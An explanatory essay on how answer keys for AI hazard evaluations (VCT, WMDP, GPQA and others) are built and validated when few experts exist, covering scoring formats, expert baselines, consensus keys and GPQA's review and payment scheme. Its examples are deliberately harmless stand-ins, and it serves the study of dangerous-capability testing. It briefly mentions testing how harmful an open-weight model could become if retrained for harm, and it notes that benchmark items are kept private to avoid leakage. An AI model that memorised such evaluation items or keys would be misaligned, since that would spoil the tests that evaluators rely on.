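# Building and validating answer keys for hazard questions when few experts exist

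## What hazard questions are and what the answer key does

A hazard question tests knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, or harmless knowledge that stands in for it. AI developers and government institutes use these questions to find out how much dangerous expertise a model could pass on to a user. The questions mostly cover biology, chemistry and nuclear topics, and some tests add cybersecurity. An item is one question with its answer options or grading rubric. The answer key lists the answer recorded as correct for each item, and the tester scores the model's responses against it. A score therefore shows how often the model agrees with the key, and it measures knowledge only as far as the key is right.

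### Why developers ask them

Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon, and a model that answers like a specialist might give some of that skill to people who lack it. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, described this danger as rare expertise becoming commonplace. Cai works at SecureBio, which writes biosecurity tests and runs them on new models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the concern. Biology novices attempted eight sets of difficult tasks, some novices using AI models and others only the web, and those with models were about four times as accurate. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the study does not show how much the models would help in a laboratory.

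Developers respond by defining in advance the level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemistry and biology. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Meta's framework also has two levels, one for medium-impact weapons and less skilled users, and the other for high-impact weapons and skilled users.

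None of these thresholds is a number, and no pass mark on a question test settles whether a model has crossed one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic drew on several evaluations for its CB-2 judgement, some automated and some run by people. Question tests are the easiest part of that evidence to collect, because a computer can mark them and the tester can put the same items to every rival model. Reflection AI ran each automated test three times on its own model, Beam, and on twelve others for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

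### One item in four formats

Suppose a student wants to know whether a yogurt culture carries a certain harmless gene. The student uses PCR, the standard way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA, and expects copies 500 base pairs long. A second tube gets the same ingredients, but with water in place of the culture's DNA. Afterward, both tubes contain plenty of DNA of the expected length. Which of these statements are correct?

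- A. One of the shared ingredients contains stray target DNA.
- B. The result does not show that the culture carries the gene.
- C. More rounds of copying would clear up the problem.
- D. Repeating the test with fresh ingredients would help to trace the problem.
- E. The DNA in the water tube consists of primers, the short starter pieces, stuck to one another.

The key is A, B and D. A careful author also stores a rationale with the key to explain why the answer is right. In this case, the rationale would be that the water tube is a control and should stay empty. DNA of exactly the expected length must have come from outside, and it could have reached the other tube too. More copying would only multiply the stray DNA, and primers stuck together make a much shorter product.

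This is a multiple-response item, scored correct only if the model chooses exactly the right set. Reflection AI writes the rule as

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of items, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for item i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model chose. The bracket counts as 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. A response of A and B earns nothing. Neither does B and D, which might well come from an expert who suspects a dirty pipette and so thinks statement A too specific. That expert understands the experiment as well as the author does, and one arguable statement has cost the whole item.

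Three of SecureBio's tests take this form, with four to ten statements per item. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work with viruses, much of it troubleshooting, and leaves out openly hazardous material. The version released in July 2026 has 279 items, down from 322 that spring, and most of them need an image. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 items on routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory depends on. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 items on laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse.

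The student's puzzle could also be written as a single-choice item, with four explanations to choose from and the letter of the most likely one as the key. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 such questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in models and testing ways to remove it. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 408 are on chemistry, and the rest are on cybersecurity. GPQA has the same four-option format but tests ordinary science. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it consists of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers.

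A short-answer item has no options. The question becomes "Why is there DNA in the water tube?" and the key becomes a phrase, perhaps "contamination with target DNA". Somebody must then decide whether to accept "carry-over from last week's run", which should count as the same answer. Most of the 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an ordinary academic test, are short-answer, and about a quarter are multiple choice. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked contributors for answers short enough to check easily and for a detailed rationale with each, and used an AI model to judge whether a response matched the key in substance. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice items about faulty laboratory protocols into short-answer ones, saying that this made the test harder and more realistic. The conversion also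 makes the key harder to write, because it must now work for answers that the author never listed.

The last format is the free answer, which a grader marks against a rubric. For the yogurt experiment, the rubric might require the response to call the result uninterpretable, name contamination as the cause and propose a way to find the source. It might also fail any response that recommends more rounds of copying. World Class Biology (WCB) uses this format for 96 questions on advanced biology that, according to SecureBio, only "a handful of world-class experts" could answer. Each question has a list of points that a response must or must not contain. When Reflection AI used the test, three AI models compared every response with the rubric and a reference explanation, and the majority decided the grade. Grading can go wrong because the rubric's list of points is wrong or because a grader misapplies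 a good list.

### How testers read a score

The lowest reference point is guessing. A guesser gets a four-option item right a quarter of the time. A multiple-response item with five statements has 32 possible answers, so a guesser gets it right about once in 32 tries, and with ten statements about once in a thousand. This is one reason scores in the two formats can't be compared directly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results in both formats for a private test of practical biology. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on the single-answer items and 42.2% on those with several correct answers, though the items were also different.

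The expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same items, is more telling. For SecureBio's tests, the specialists had not seen the questions before and often answered only those in their own field. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. By SecureBio's figures, a score of 33% on the MBCT or 31% on the HPCT beats the median expert, and 14% on WCB beats the average one. On the VCT items that need no image, experts scored 21.1%.

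All-or-nothing marking partly explains why those numbers look poor for people working in their own subject. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right in only 33% of items (0.8 to the fifth power). With ten statements, this falls to 11%.

Evaluators turn a group of experts' scores into a baseline in different ways. SecureBio often reports a model's percentile, the share of experts it outscores. OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs on its converted protocol questions and reported two baselines, 42% for the median expert and 54% for the experts' consensus. A model scoring 48% would beat the median expert but fall short of the consensus.

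Developers also compare a model with others already available, which can reverse the impression given by the expert baseline. Meta's Code World Model scored 31.2% on the HPCT, level with the expert figure, which might be alarming on its own. But the freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1%, and Meta concluded from this and similar comparisons that releasing its own model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk.

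Low scores also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. That seems right if the model tried to answer, but some models refuse. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined to answer more than 90% of the HPCT, and Reflection AI counts refusals on that test as wrong answers. Formatting errors can also lower scores. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring software treated clear choices as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it.

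### Stand-in questions

A complete set of questions and correct answers on how to build a weapon would help someone build one. Many test writers therefore ask about closely related topics, on the assumption that people who know those topics also tend to have the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge that worried them. By analogy, a test of skill at cracking bank vaults could ask how a combination lock works (a precursor), how a locksmith opens a jammed filing cabinet (a neighbour) or which drill bits cut hardened steel (a component).

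The team then removed questions that still looked dangerous. They immediately dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers helped check the set against American export controls. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a short public account of the project, adds that the most hazardous questions stayed in a private set. When the researchers removed the knowledge behind the public questions from a model, this also removed the knowledge behind the private ones. This is fair evidence that the public questions are closely related to the hazardous knowledge they stand in for, but it comes from one method of removing knowledge and does not show how well a public score predicts the help a model could give.

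Meta took a different approach for its private tests. Outside specialists picked 15 "proxy agents", low-risk organisms whose properties resemble those of dangerous ones, and wrote detailed laboratory protocols for growing them. With variants, there were 60 protocols, from which the team wrote 400 single-choice questions. Using proxies makes the answer key easier to check, because ordinary laboratories can handle the organisms and many more biologists may look at the questions. But confirming that a proxy behaves like the dangerous organism in the respect that matters still requires someone who knows both.

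### Who can check the key

One sample question in HLE asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Anyone can check whether a model's number matches the key, but hardly anyone can tell whether the key is right, and a doctorate in another field, such as chemistry, doesn't help. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical study of more than 19,000 test items, had the same problem with GPQA. Non-experts could not reliably judge the answers, so the study treated GPQA's key as correct for its main comparison.

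Outsiders can inspect GPQA and HLE, and have examined both at length. HLE bans questions about weapons of mass destruction. Its organisers published the questions and invited public corrections after release, so a specialist who doubts an answer can look it up and object. Most of what is known about errors in very hard questions comes from ordinary science tests like these.

Answer keys for hazard tests are hard to check for two further reasons. First, much of what the tests cover is tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* locates it in "lab meetings and hallway conversations", so reviewers cannot look it up. Second, the tests' owners keep many items private because they fear spreading the knowledge or letting the answers leak into the training data of future models. A specialist who could quickly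 settle a doubtful item may therefore never be allowed to see it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, even the researchers who collected the human answers had no access to the private keys.

The expert baselines show how much depends on those few people. The median specialist who took the HPCT chose a different set of statements from the key on more than two thirds of the items. Most of these disagreements may well be mistakes by the specialist, who answered in half an hour with no colleague to ask. Some may be errors in the key, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

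## What makes an answer correct: documents, experiments and expert consensus

The correct answer to a question may come from a published source, an experiment or a calculation. Where none of these settles the matter, the author can only record what several experts agree on, and the result is a consensus key. Much of what hazard tests ask about has to be settled by consensus, and two tests show how difficult that can be. On SecureBio's VCT, virologists usually fail to give the answer that other virologists agreed on. On a private OpenAI test, the experts' most common answer differs from the key on a fifth of the items.

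### Answers in print

If an item asks for the boiling point of ethanol, a validator with no special experience can look it up in a handbook. Many chemistry and nuclear items can be checked against documents in this way, since reference works list the properties of compounds and isotopes. The handbook may be wrong, but anyone can read the entry and trace its source.

Documents can also support harder questions. ProtocolQA, the public set that OpenAI converted into short-answer questions, is based on published laboratory protocols. According to Meta, the question writers changed or left out a step, and the test-taker must work out from a bad result which step needs correcting. For example, a yogurt recipe might tell the cook to let the heated milk cool before adding the culture. If the altered version leaves this out and the milk never sets, the correct answer is "let the milk cool first",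 which the original recipe supports.

The recipe supports only part of the key, though. It is good evidence that cooling the milk works, but a dead starter culture would also leave the milk runny. Meta calls the outcomes in ProtocolQA hypothetical, so the question writer is inferring that the planted mistake causes the bad result. In a multiple-choice item, the writer can leave the dead starter out of the options, but a test-taker may well propose it in a short-answer version.

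A model with web access can also find a published answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous OpenAI's gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. When they gave models a browser for the protocol questions, they had to block sites that host the original protocols. For VCT, SecureBio went further and removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching. That makes sense if the aim is to measure scarce knowledge, but it also excludes many of the questions whose answer keys are easiest to defend.

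### Answers that someone can work out or test

A calculation is almost as good a basis for an answer as a document, and sometimes better. If two primers mark out the stretch of a known gene from position 1,201 to position 1,700, the copies will be 500 base pairs long, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic. SeqQA, another public set that Meta used, consists of routine sequence problems of this sort. Nuclear questions can often be settled by calculation too. For example, a medical tracer with a half-life of six hours falls to a sixteenth of its starting amount in a day.

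Some calculations are predictions. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio scored some protein-design tasks against a database entry or published measurements, and at least one partly against estimates from software that predicts how a protein will behave. Any score that relies on those estimates will be wrong if the software is wrong about the protein.

For most bench questions, the best way to establish the correct answer would be to run the experiment. For the student's contaminated PCR, that means buying fresh ingredients and repeating the test, which takes an afternoon. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comes fairly close to this standard. According to Wallace and colleagues, scientists with PhDs wrote protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then introduced an error into one step and described the failed result. Each scientist therefore knew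 from experience that the correct version worked. But the scientists were asked for protocols they had used, not for errors they had made, so the failed result could still be an educated guess.

Unpublished results would be a particularly good basis for an answer key, because they are real evidence and cannot be found by searching. In an informal test of GPT-5.5, a SecureBio expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, asked what experiments to run, and compared its proposals with a completed but unpublished study. The proposals largely matched the study. However, only people with access to the study can check such a comparison, and it loses its value as a test once the study is published.

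### Why consensus is often all that is left

Nobody can run the decisive experiment for many of the most important questions. Testing whether a step in growing a dangerous pathogen works requires growing it, which takes a high-containment laboratory and official permission. For some weapons questions, the experiment would amount to making the weapon. Governments that once did such work have little reason to publish their notes.

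Answers that rest on tacit knowledge also have no document to check them against. A virologist may know that cells from a certain supplier grow poorly for a week after thawing, but no journal would publish that. Few laboratories would spend a month establishing why an experiment failed when they could change three things at once and continue their work.

Some questions also require judgement. A VCT item about what went wrong has a true answer, even if nobody knows it, but one about what to do next may have no single correct answer. Whether the student with the contaminated PCR should replace every ingredient at once or test them one by one depends on the price of the ingredients and the value of the student's time. Experts can agree on sensible advice, but no experiment would prove the alternative wrong.

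This kind of answer key can depend on very few people. SecureBio describes each VCT answer as the consensus of "a few virologists". For a set of long-form questions on biological threats, OpenAI wrote the rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security settings. OpenAI then adjusted the rubrics after feedback from one trusted biosecurity expert (OpenAI, 2025, *o3 and o4-mini System Card*).

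### Does the virologists' low score discredit the VCT key?

Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions that SecureBio chose to match their stated areas of expertise. OpenAI has since called this figure a median, but SecureBio, which ran the test, calls it an average. If the key were a set of documented facts, the score would show only that the virologists didn't know them. With a key based on expert consensus, the low score is a more serious problem, because a sceptic could use it to question the answers themselves.

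1. The only ground for each VCT answer is that a few virologists agreed on it.
2. If virologists really agree on an answer, another virologist in the same specialty should usually give it.
3. Virologists tested in their own specialties gave the recorded answer only 22.1% of the time.
4. So virologists do not really agree on the recorded answers, and the key has lost its only ground.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is close to SecureBio's own description. The trouble lies in what counts as giving the recorded answer: under VCT's all-or-nothing marking, an expert who agrees with most of the key can still score nothing. If the expert judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole item right is

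0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.22

or 22%, almost exactly the observed score. With four statements, the same score would correspond to 69% agreement on each, and with ten, to 86%.

These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. Errors on the same item are unlikely to be independent, because an expert who misreads the scenario will probably get several statements wrong. If every failed five-statement item contained exactly one wrong judgement, the experts would have agreed with the key on 84% of statements. If every failed item contained exactly four, they would have agreed on only 38%. The experts' answers to each statement would show which figure is closer.

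Even 74% is only about halfway from the 50% expected by chance to full agreement, and the experts had picked the subjects themselves. There is also some evidence that the scoring rule does not fully explain the low scores. OpenAI used 350 of SecureBio's virology questions in single-choice form, in what Wallace and colleagues describe as an earlier version of VCT. The average human score was 40%, even though choosing only one option made a lucky guess more likely. The questions were not identical, and the experts may not have been either, but specialists seem to miss the recorded answer more often than not even under this more lenient rule.

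A better reply, based on how laboratories work, is that a specialist who doesn't know the answer may know a colleague who would. SecureBio's account includes its author's memories of a virology PhD, in which a failed experiment meant consulting colleagues who had each spent between two and twenty years on variations of one technique. Two microbiologists may both list "bacterial culture" as their expertise when one has grown yogurt bacteria for a decade and the other has only worked with soil. The soil specialist could easily get a question about yogurt wrong even if every dairy microbiologist would give the same answer. If so, the premise that another specialist should usually give the agreed answer is false, because the specialty is far narrower than its name suggests.

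Scientists apparently do badly on one another's laboratory problems even when the answer key has firmer support than consensus. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, so most of the 12 scientists with PhDs scored lower. The questions are short-answer, with no set of statements to match, and each key comes from someone who had used the protocol.

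But the defence that expertise is narrowly specialised also implies that few people can validate the answer key. If only three people in the building can answer the question about yogurt, only those three can check its key. SecureBio matched questions to experts so that nobody would face an unfamiliar method. The coarser that matching was, the fewer competent validators there can have been.

### What the models' scores add

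When VCT came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions those virologists had answered. By mid-2026, the newest OpenAI model scored about 54%, above every expert tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's explanation is that individual virologists are worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while models are good at it. Models are trained on papers, patents and forum posts from thousands of laboratories, and SecureBio suggests that their answers reflect "the wisdom of the crowd".

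Models' agreement with the key is the best evidence that it contains real knowledge. If the recorded answers were a few people's quirks, a model would have no way to guess them, let alone twice as often as a working virologist. On five-statement items, an exact-match score of 54% corresponds to about 88% agreement on each statement, assuming independence. Reflection AI found similar scores, between 50% and 57%, for six models from five developers on the items that need no image.

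The models' answers could still reflect a widely repeated mistake. A model that has learned a field's beliefs will reproduce the false ones along with the true ones, and its false answers will be marked correct if the people who wrote the key share those beliefs. Question writers also tend to make wrong statements a little too sweeping, and a model trained on many exams may have learned to recognize this pattern.

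For GPQA, a test of ordinary science, OpenAI gives the expert baseline as 70% and reports that GPT-5.2 later scored 92%. The model therefore agreed with the key on most of the questions that the experts missed, which suggests that the experts were usually wrong on those questions and the key was right. GPQA is public, so some of its answers may have leaked into the model's training data. Still, it shows that experts can score well below a model without the key being bad.

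The sceptic's argument therefore does not prove that the VCT key is worthless, but it does show that the expert score cannot establish that the key is correct. Suppose a fifth of the recorded answers were wrong and no virologist ever matched a wrong one. Deleting those items would raise the average only from 22.1% to about 28%, and a reader could not tell from either number whether the key was sound. SecureBio itself noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the recorded answer, and it wondered how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

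### The fifth of items where experts and key part ways

OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test raises the opposite problem, because the experts as a group do rather well on it. OpenAI built the multiple-choice set with Gryphon Scientific and has never published it. Some questions require knowledge that a person could get only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others are about faults that only people who have tried the protocol know. The experts who took the test had a PhD in a relevant subject, such as virology or genetics, and at least a year of laboratory experience.

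OpenAI reports two baselines, a score of 63% for the expert at the 80th percentile and a "consensus" score of 80%. Wallace and colleagues define the consensus score as the score of the experts' most common answer, so that answer matched the key on 80% of items. If the key had come from the experts' vote, the two would have matched on every item. The recorded answers must rest on something else, presumably what Gryphon's specialists knew or had learned from others.

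The gap between 63% and 80% is evidence that the key is sound. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but if the recorded answers were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect a vote to match them more often than a good individual does. The consensus also beat the median expert on OpenAI's protocol questions, but Wallace and colleagues label that consensus figure as the score of the 80th-percentile expert, so it is risky to rely on it.

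On the other 20% of items, the vote went against the key. The questions are meant to be obscure, but ignorance alone does not usually make a group choose the wrong option. Something must generally lead people to the same wrong option. Suppose ten experts answer an item with four options. Two know the answer, and the other eight guess, spreading their votes evenly. The correct option gets four votes and each of the others gets two, so the vote is right even though most of the experts guessed.

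That something could be a tempting misconception, which a skilled question writer would include on purpose. In that case the key is right and the item works as intended. The experts could also be right and the recorded answer wrong. Or two options may both be defensible, with the experts preferring one and the question's author the other. With a small panel, a few unlucky guesses might be enough. OpenAI's system cards give only the total, so we can't divide the 20% among these explanations.

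The 20% dispute rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the key's error rate. All of the disputed answers could be correct, and some of the undisputed 80% could be wrong if the experts and the author learned the same mistake from the same source.

The uncertainty matters because OpenAI uses the consensus score as a threshold for models to beat. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, no model had beaten it, although GPT-5.2 would have reached 83.33% if its refusals counted as passes. If half of the disputed answers were wrong and everything else in the key were right, a model that answered every item correctly would score 90%, so a score of 80% would be only 10 points below that of a fully accurate model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company was still using the set in April 2026.

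### Should a tester treat consensus as truth?

There is a good case for using expert consensus to decide which answers are correct. Experts' beliefs about laboratory work come mostly from experiments, even if nobody wrote those experiments up, and several experts who reached the same view separately have in effect pooled their results. Testing only what someone has published or can calculate would leave out the practical knowledge that is supposed to separate a specialist from a novice with a search engine.

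Consensus may also be the right target because a tester wants to know whether a model can stand in for an experienced colleague, who would sometimes be wrong. A novice who gets the advice that most virologists would give has received expert help, even if some of it would fail in a controlled experiment. On this view, errors in a consensus key hardly matter if a competent adviser would make them too.

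The first argument against relying on expert consensus is that the expert who disagrees may be right. Imagine that a dairy's yogurt has stopped setting. Four microbiologists blame an old starter culture. A fifth, who lost a month to traces of antibiotic in milk years ago, suspects the same problem here and is right. If the tester goes by the majority, the key will be "old starter", and it will mark wrong both the one person with direct experience and any model that reasons its way to the antibiotic. A dairy can settle the argument with a cheap test of the milk, but for a question about a dangerous pathogen there may be no such test, and the mistake can stay in the key for as long as the majority believes it.

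The less common an experience is, the more likely the people who have had it are to be outvoted by people who have not. A vote among scientists with a PhD and a year at the bench is therefore a poor way to check an answer that, by design, only someone who has tried the protocol would know. It would be better to ask each dissenter for a reason, and to give more weight to "I have done this" than to "I would expect this".

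How far to trust a consensus key therefore depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Consensus seems a reasonable standard for testing whether a model could help a novice with established methods, because that help consists of advice practitioners ordinarily give one another. It is a much weaker standard for Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, because a model whose answers were more accurate than the consensus would lose marks wherever the two differed.

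## How experts review and independently answer the questions

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence for an answer if they reached it separately. When two microbiologists work alone and arrive at the same answer, they test it much more thoroughly than when one only reads the other's answer and finds nothing wrong. Question writers use both methods, often on the same item. The best-documented example is GPQA, the ordinary science test. An anonymous online summary of its paper, *GPQA*, describes the steps, the rates of pay and the rules for keeping a question. The hazard tests use parts of the same procedure.

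### From first draft to second expert

The GPQA team hired 61 freelancers who had a PhD or were working towards one. Each writer produced four-option questions that a colleague in the same field should be able to answer without seeing the options. The writer also explained why the recorded answer was right and why each of the other options was tempting but wrong. A writer who has made a careless mistake, such as marking the wrong letter or dropping a minus sign, will probably notice it while writing the explanation, but this step doesn't correct a false belief that the writer holds.

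Suppose a food chemist asks why a loaf of bread has gone firm after three days on the counter. The recorded answer is that the starch has recrystallised. Another option is that the loaf has dried out.

Without seeing the key, another expert in the same field answers the question and comments on it. This validator might well choose "dried out", since an unwrapped loaf does lose water. The chemist was thinking of a loaf in a sealed bag but forgot to mention the bag. Blind answering is very good at exposing questions that leave out something the author knows, because someone who reads the question and the key together tends to fill in the missing detail without noticing. But if both experts learned the same error from the same textbook, the validator will repeat it, and a validator who guesses still has a one-in-four chance of matching the key.

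The author then revises the question. The chemist adds the bag to the question and states that the loaf weighs the same as it did on the first day, which rules out drying. Revision removes ambiguity but can introduce new faults. Because the author decides what to change, an author who is told that the key looks wrong may reword the question to fit the key.

A second expert answers the revised question from scratch. This is the only expert answer to the final wording, because the first expert saw a draft. The second expert also comments on the question, but the author does not revise it again, so the team can only drop a question that still has a fault or accept it as it is.

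Three non-experts also try the revised question, using the whole web. They are specialists in other fields, so a physicist might get a question on chemistry. They test whether a clever outsider could look the answer up. The bread question would fail this test even though its key is correct, because a short search explains why bread goes stale, and all three would probably choose starch.

After answering, the experts read the question author's explanation and said whether they now considered the recorded answer uncontroversially correct. Those who had answered incorrectly explained what went wrong. The team read the comments on all 191 questions that the second expert had missed and sorted them into eight categories, to separate the experts' own mistakes from ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and wrong answer keys.

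These judgements decided which questions were kept. The fullest set has 546 questions, and the main version, with 448, leaves out those that were clearly too easy or had no single defensible answer. It keeps some questions that an expert got wrong, provided the expert later showed that they understood the mistake. A stricter "diamond" set has 198 questions. For each of these, most of the non-experts had to fail, and either both experts had to match the key or one had to match it while the other clearly explained the error.

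### What the payments reward

The author of a GPQA question received $10, plus $20 for each expert who matched the key and $15 for each non-expert who did not. There was a further $30 if both experts matched it and at least two of the three non-experts failed. A question that worked perfectly therefore earned

10 + (2 × 20) + (3 × 15) + 30 = $125

while the bread question, which everybody gets right, would earn only $50. Authors had a strong reason to write clearly, because a single expert who misread the question cost them $50, the $20 for that expert and the $30 bonus.

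The scheme does less to discourage wrong keys. If the key is wrong and nobody matches it, the author still earns $10 plus $45 for the three non-experts whose answers didn't match, or $55 in total. That is slightly more than the author earns for the bread question, which is sound but easy. Authors have no good reason to aim for $55 when they could earn $125, but an honest mistake costs them less than one might expect.

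Expert validators received $10 and another $10 for a correct answer, which in practice meant one that matched the key. A validator who suspected that the question's author had fallen for a popular misconception would therefore earn more by choosing the misconception. The first validator could earn extra if the second expert later matched the key and most non-experts answered incorrectly. This gave the first validator a good reason to report faults, including a wrong key, because fixing them made the second expert more likely to match the key. The second expert had no comparable reason to report faults, because the question would not be revised again.

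The non-experts were offered the largest bonus for a correct answer, $30 on top of their $10 base pay. This matters because the search test is uninformative if people give up quickly. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question, but they averaged 37, and a fifth of them spent 45 or more.

### Why a blind answer is better evidence than approval

A validator who answers a four-option question correctly 65% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, would match a correct key 65% of the time. If the key is wrong, the validator would choose the same wrong option only about 12% of the time (35% divided by three). A match is therefore more than five times as likely when the key is right than when it is wrong.

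Now suppose the same person reads the key and the author's explanation and judges only whether they seem correct. The reader will approve nearly all right keys, say 95%, but will also approve many wrong ones, because their authors believed the explanations and tried to make them convincing. For approval to be as informative as the blind answer, the reader would have to reject about 83% of wrong keys, which would be hard for someone who could not have answered a third of the questions unaided.

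GPQA allows a rough comparison of independent answering and review, because the same experts did both. The second experts matched the key on about 65% of the questions. After reading the explanations, they agreed that the answer was uncontroversially correct on about 85%. So on at least a fifth of the questions, an expert chose one option and then endorsed another. If the team had shown them the key from the start, it might have recorded 85% approval and missed these disagreements.

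Many of those changes of mind were surely justified, since a good explanation can remind a chemist of a reaction they had forgotten. But an explanation can also persuade a reviewer to drop a correct objection, and the reviewer's approval alone doesn't show which happened.

Open review lets a reader follow the author's reasoning line by line, notice an out-of-date reference or suggest better wording. A blind answer of "B" doesn't show how the validator reached it, and two validators may choose B for different reasons, one of them bad. A blind answer is also uninformative when the validator doesn't know the subject well enough, which is common with very hard questions.

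Experts can both answer a question and review its key if they answer first and see the explanation afterwards, as in GPQA. An expert who has seen the key can no longer give a blind answer to that question. This hardly matters in a field with thousands of chemists, but if only three people can answer the question, showing one of them the key for a quick opinion leaves only two who can answer it blind.

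### How 65% became 74%

*Dataset Card for GPQA*, by Rein, Hou and colleagues, describes the 448 questions and gives the main results, published in 2023. Experts scored 65%, or 74% when the team excluded clear mistakes the experts later recognised. Non-experts scored 34%, and the best system the team built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 39%.

The human scores come from the fuller set of 546 questions. According to the *GPQA* summary, experts scored 71.9% on the 448 questions and 81.3% on the diamond set, while non-experts scored 30.4% and 22.1%. Much of this widening gap comes from how the questions were selected. Dropping questions that experts missed raises the experts' score even if the remaining keys are no better. The non-experts' 22.1% is worse than guessing mainly because the diamond set includes only questions that most of them got wrong.

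Judging by the experts' own reports, poor matching does not fully explain why they missed a third of the questions. About 91% of validators said they had enough expertise to answer. Even if everyone else got every question wrong, those who felt qualified scored at most about 71%. Either they overestimated their expertise, or they made slips, or some of the questions were faulty.

The adjustment from 65% to 74% is meant to exclude slips. If a chemist miscounts the carbon atoms and later says so, the wrong answer is not evidence of a fault in the question or its key. The adjustment reclassifies 9 of the 35 percentage points of wrong answers, or about a quarter.

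The team learned of these mistakes from validators who had just read the author's explanation, which could persuade them that a correct answer was wrong. Suppose the food chemist had believed that bread goes stale because it dries out and had recorded that as the answer for a loaf in a bag. A validator correctly chooses starch, then reads in the chemist's explanation that plastic bags let some water vapour through and that crumb stiffens as it loses water. Both statements are true, and the validator, who may never have measured how much water a bagged loaf loses, writes "I forgot that the bag isn't airtight". Under GPQA's rules, this can count as the validator's mistake, and the question can stay with the wrong answer in its key.

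A validator has several reasons to concede in such a case. The author has spent longer on the problem, and the explanation answers objections in advance. Arguing takes time, and the validator is not paid extra for it. Some people also find it easier to believe they have missed something than that a published specialist is wrong about their own field.

The opposite error can also occur, when a validator who was wrong refuses to admit it or leaves a comment too vague to classify. The disagreement then counts against a sound question. The 74% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of correct keys, and the remaining 26% is not a key error rate.

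The result also depends on how generously one reads the second experts' comments. In 46% of the 191 cases, the second expert either acknowledged a mistake or showed that they understood the reasoning of the question's author. Counting all of these as mistakes by the second expert would raise the figure from 65% to about 81%. The published estimate is 74% to 76%, so the team evidently counted only the clearer cases. That caution seems right, because an expert can understand the author's reasoning without having been wrong.

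 The validator could do the same and still be right about the starch.

Concessions matter even in the diamond set, which developers treat as the most reliable part of GPQA. Experts scored 81.3% on it, so nearly one in five of their answers missed the key. Under the set's rules, the expert later explained each of those misses as a mistake, so these questions were included partly because an expert changed their mind.

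A test's owner could measure how much to trust validators who change their minds after seeing the key. Question writers already know why each wrong option is tempting, so they could write a persuasive explanation for one of them and show it to some validators as if it were the real key. If validators conceded to 5% of these decoys, their concessions to real keys would be good evidence that those keys are right, but at 40% the team would have to treat a concession as little more than politeness. The decoys would take up expert time, and the team would have to tell the validators about the deception afterwards.

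### What the search test establishes

The non-expert search test shows that a question is hard to answer without training in the field, and GPQA provides good evidence of this. Authors first tried the searches an outsider would try. Three motivated specialists from other fields then spent half an hour or more on each question and did only modestly better than guessing. The team also trained two simple programs to pick the answer from the text of the options alone. Both scored about 25%, so the wording of the options did not obviously reveal the answer.

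Experts outscored non-experts by much more in chemistry (72.0% to 31.4%) than in biology (66.7% to 43.2%). Biology questions may be easier to research, which would be a problem for hazard tests, since most of them are about biology.

In 2023, "hard to search" meant only that non-experts struggled to answer a question using the web without language models. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did far better with AI models than with the web alone, so a question can pass the search test and still be fairly easy for an outsider with ordinary modern tools.

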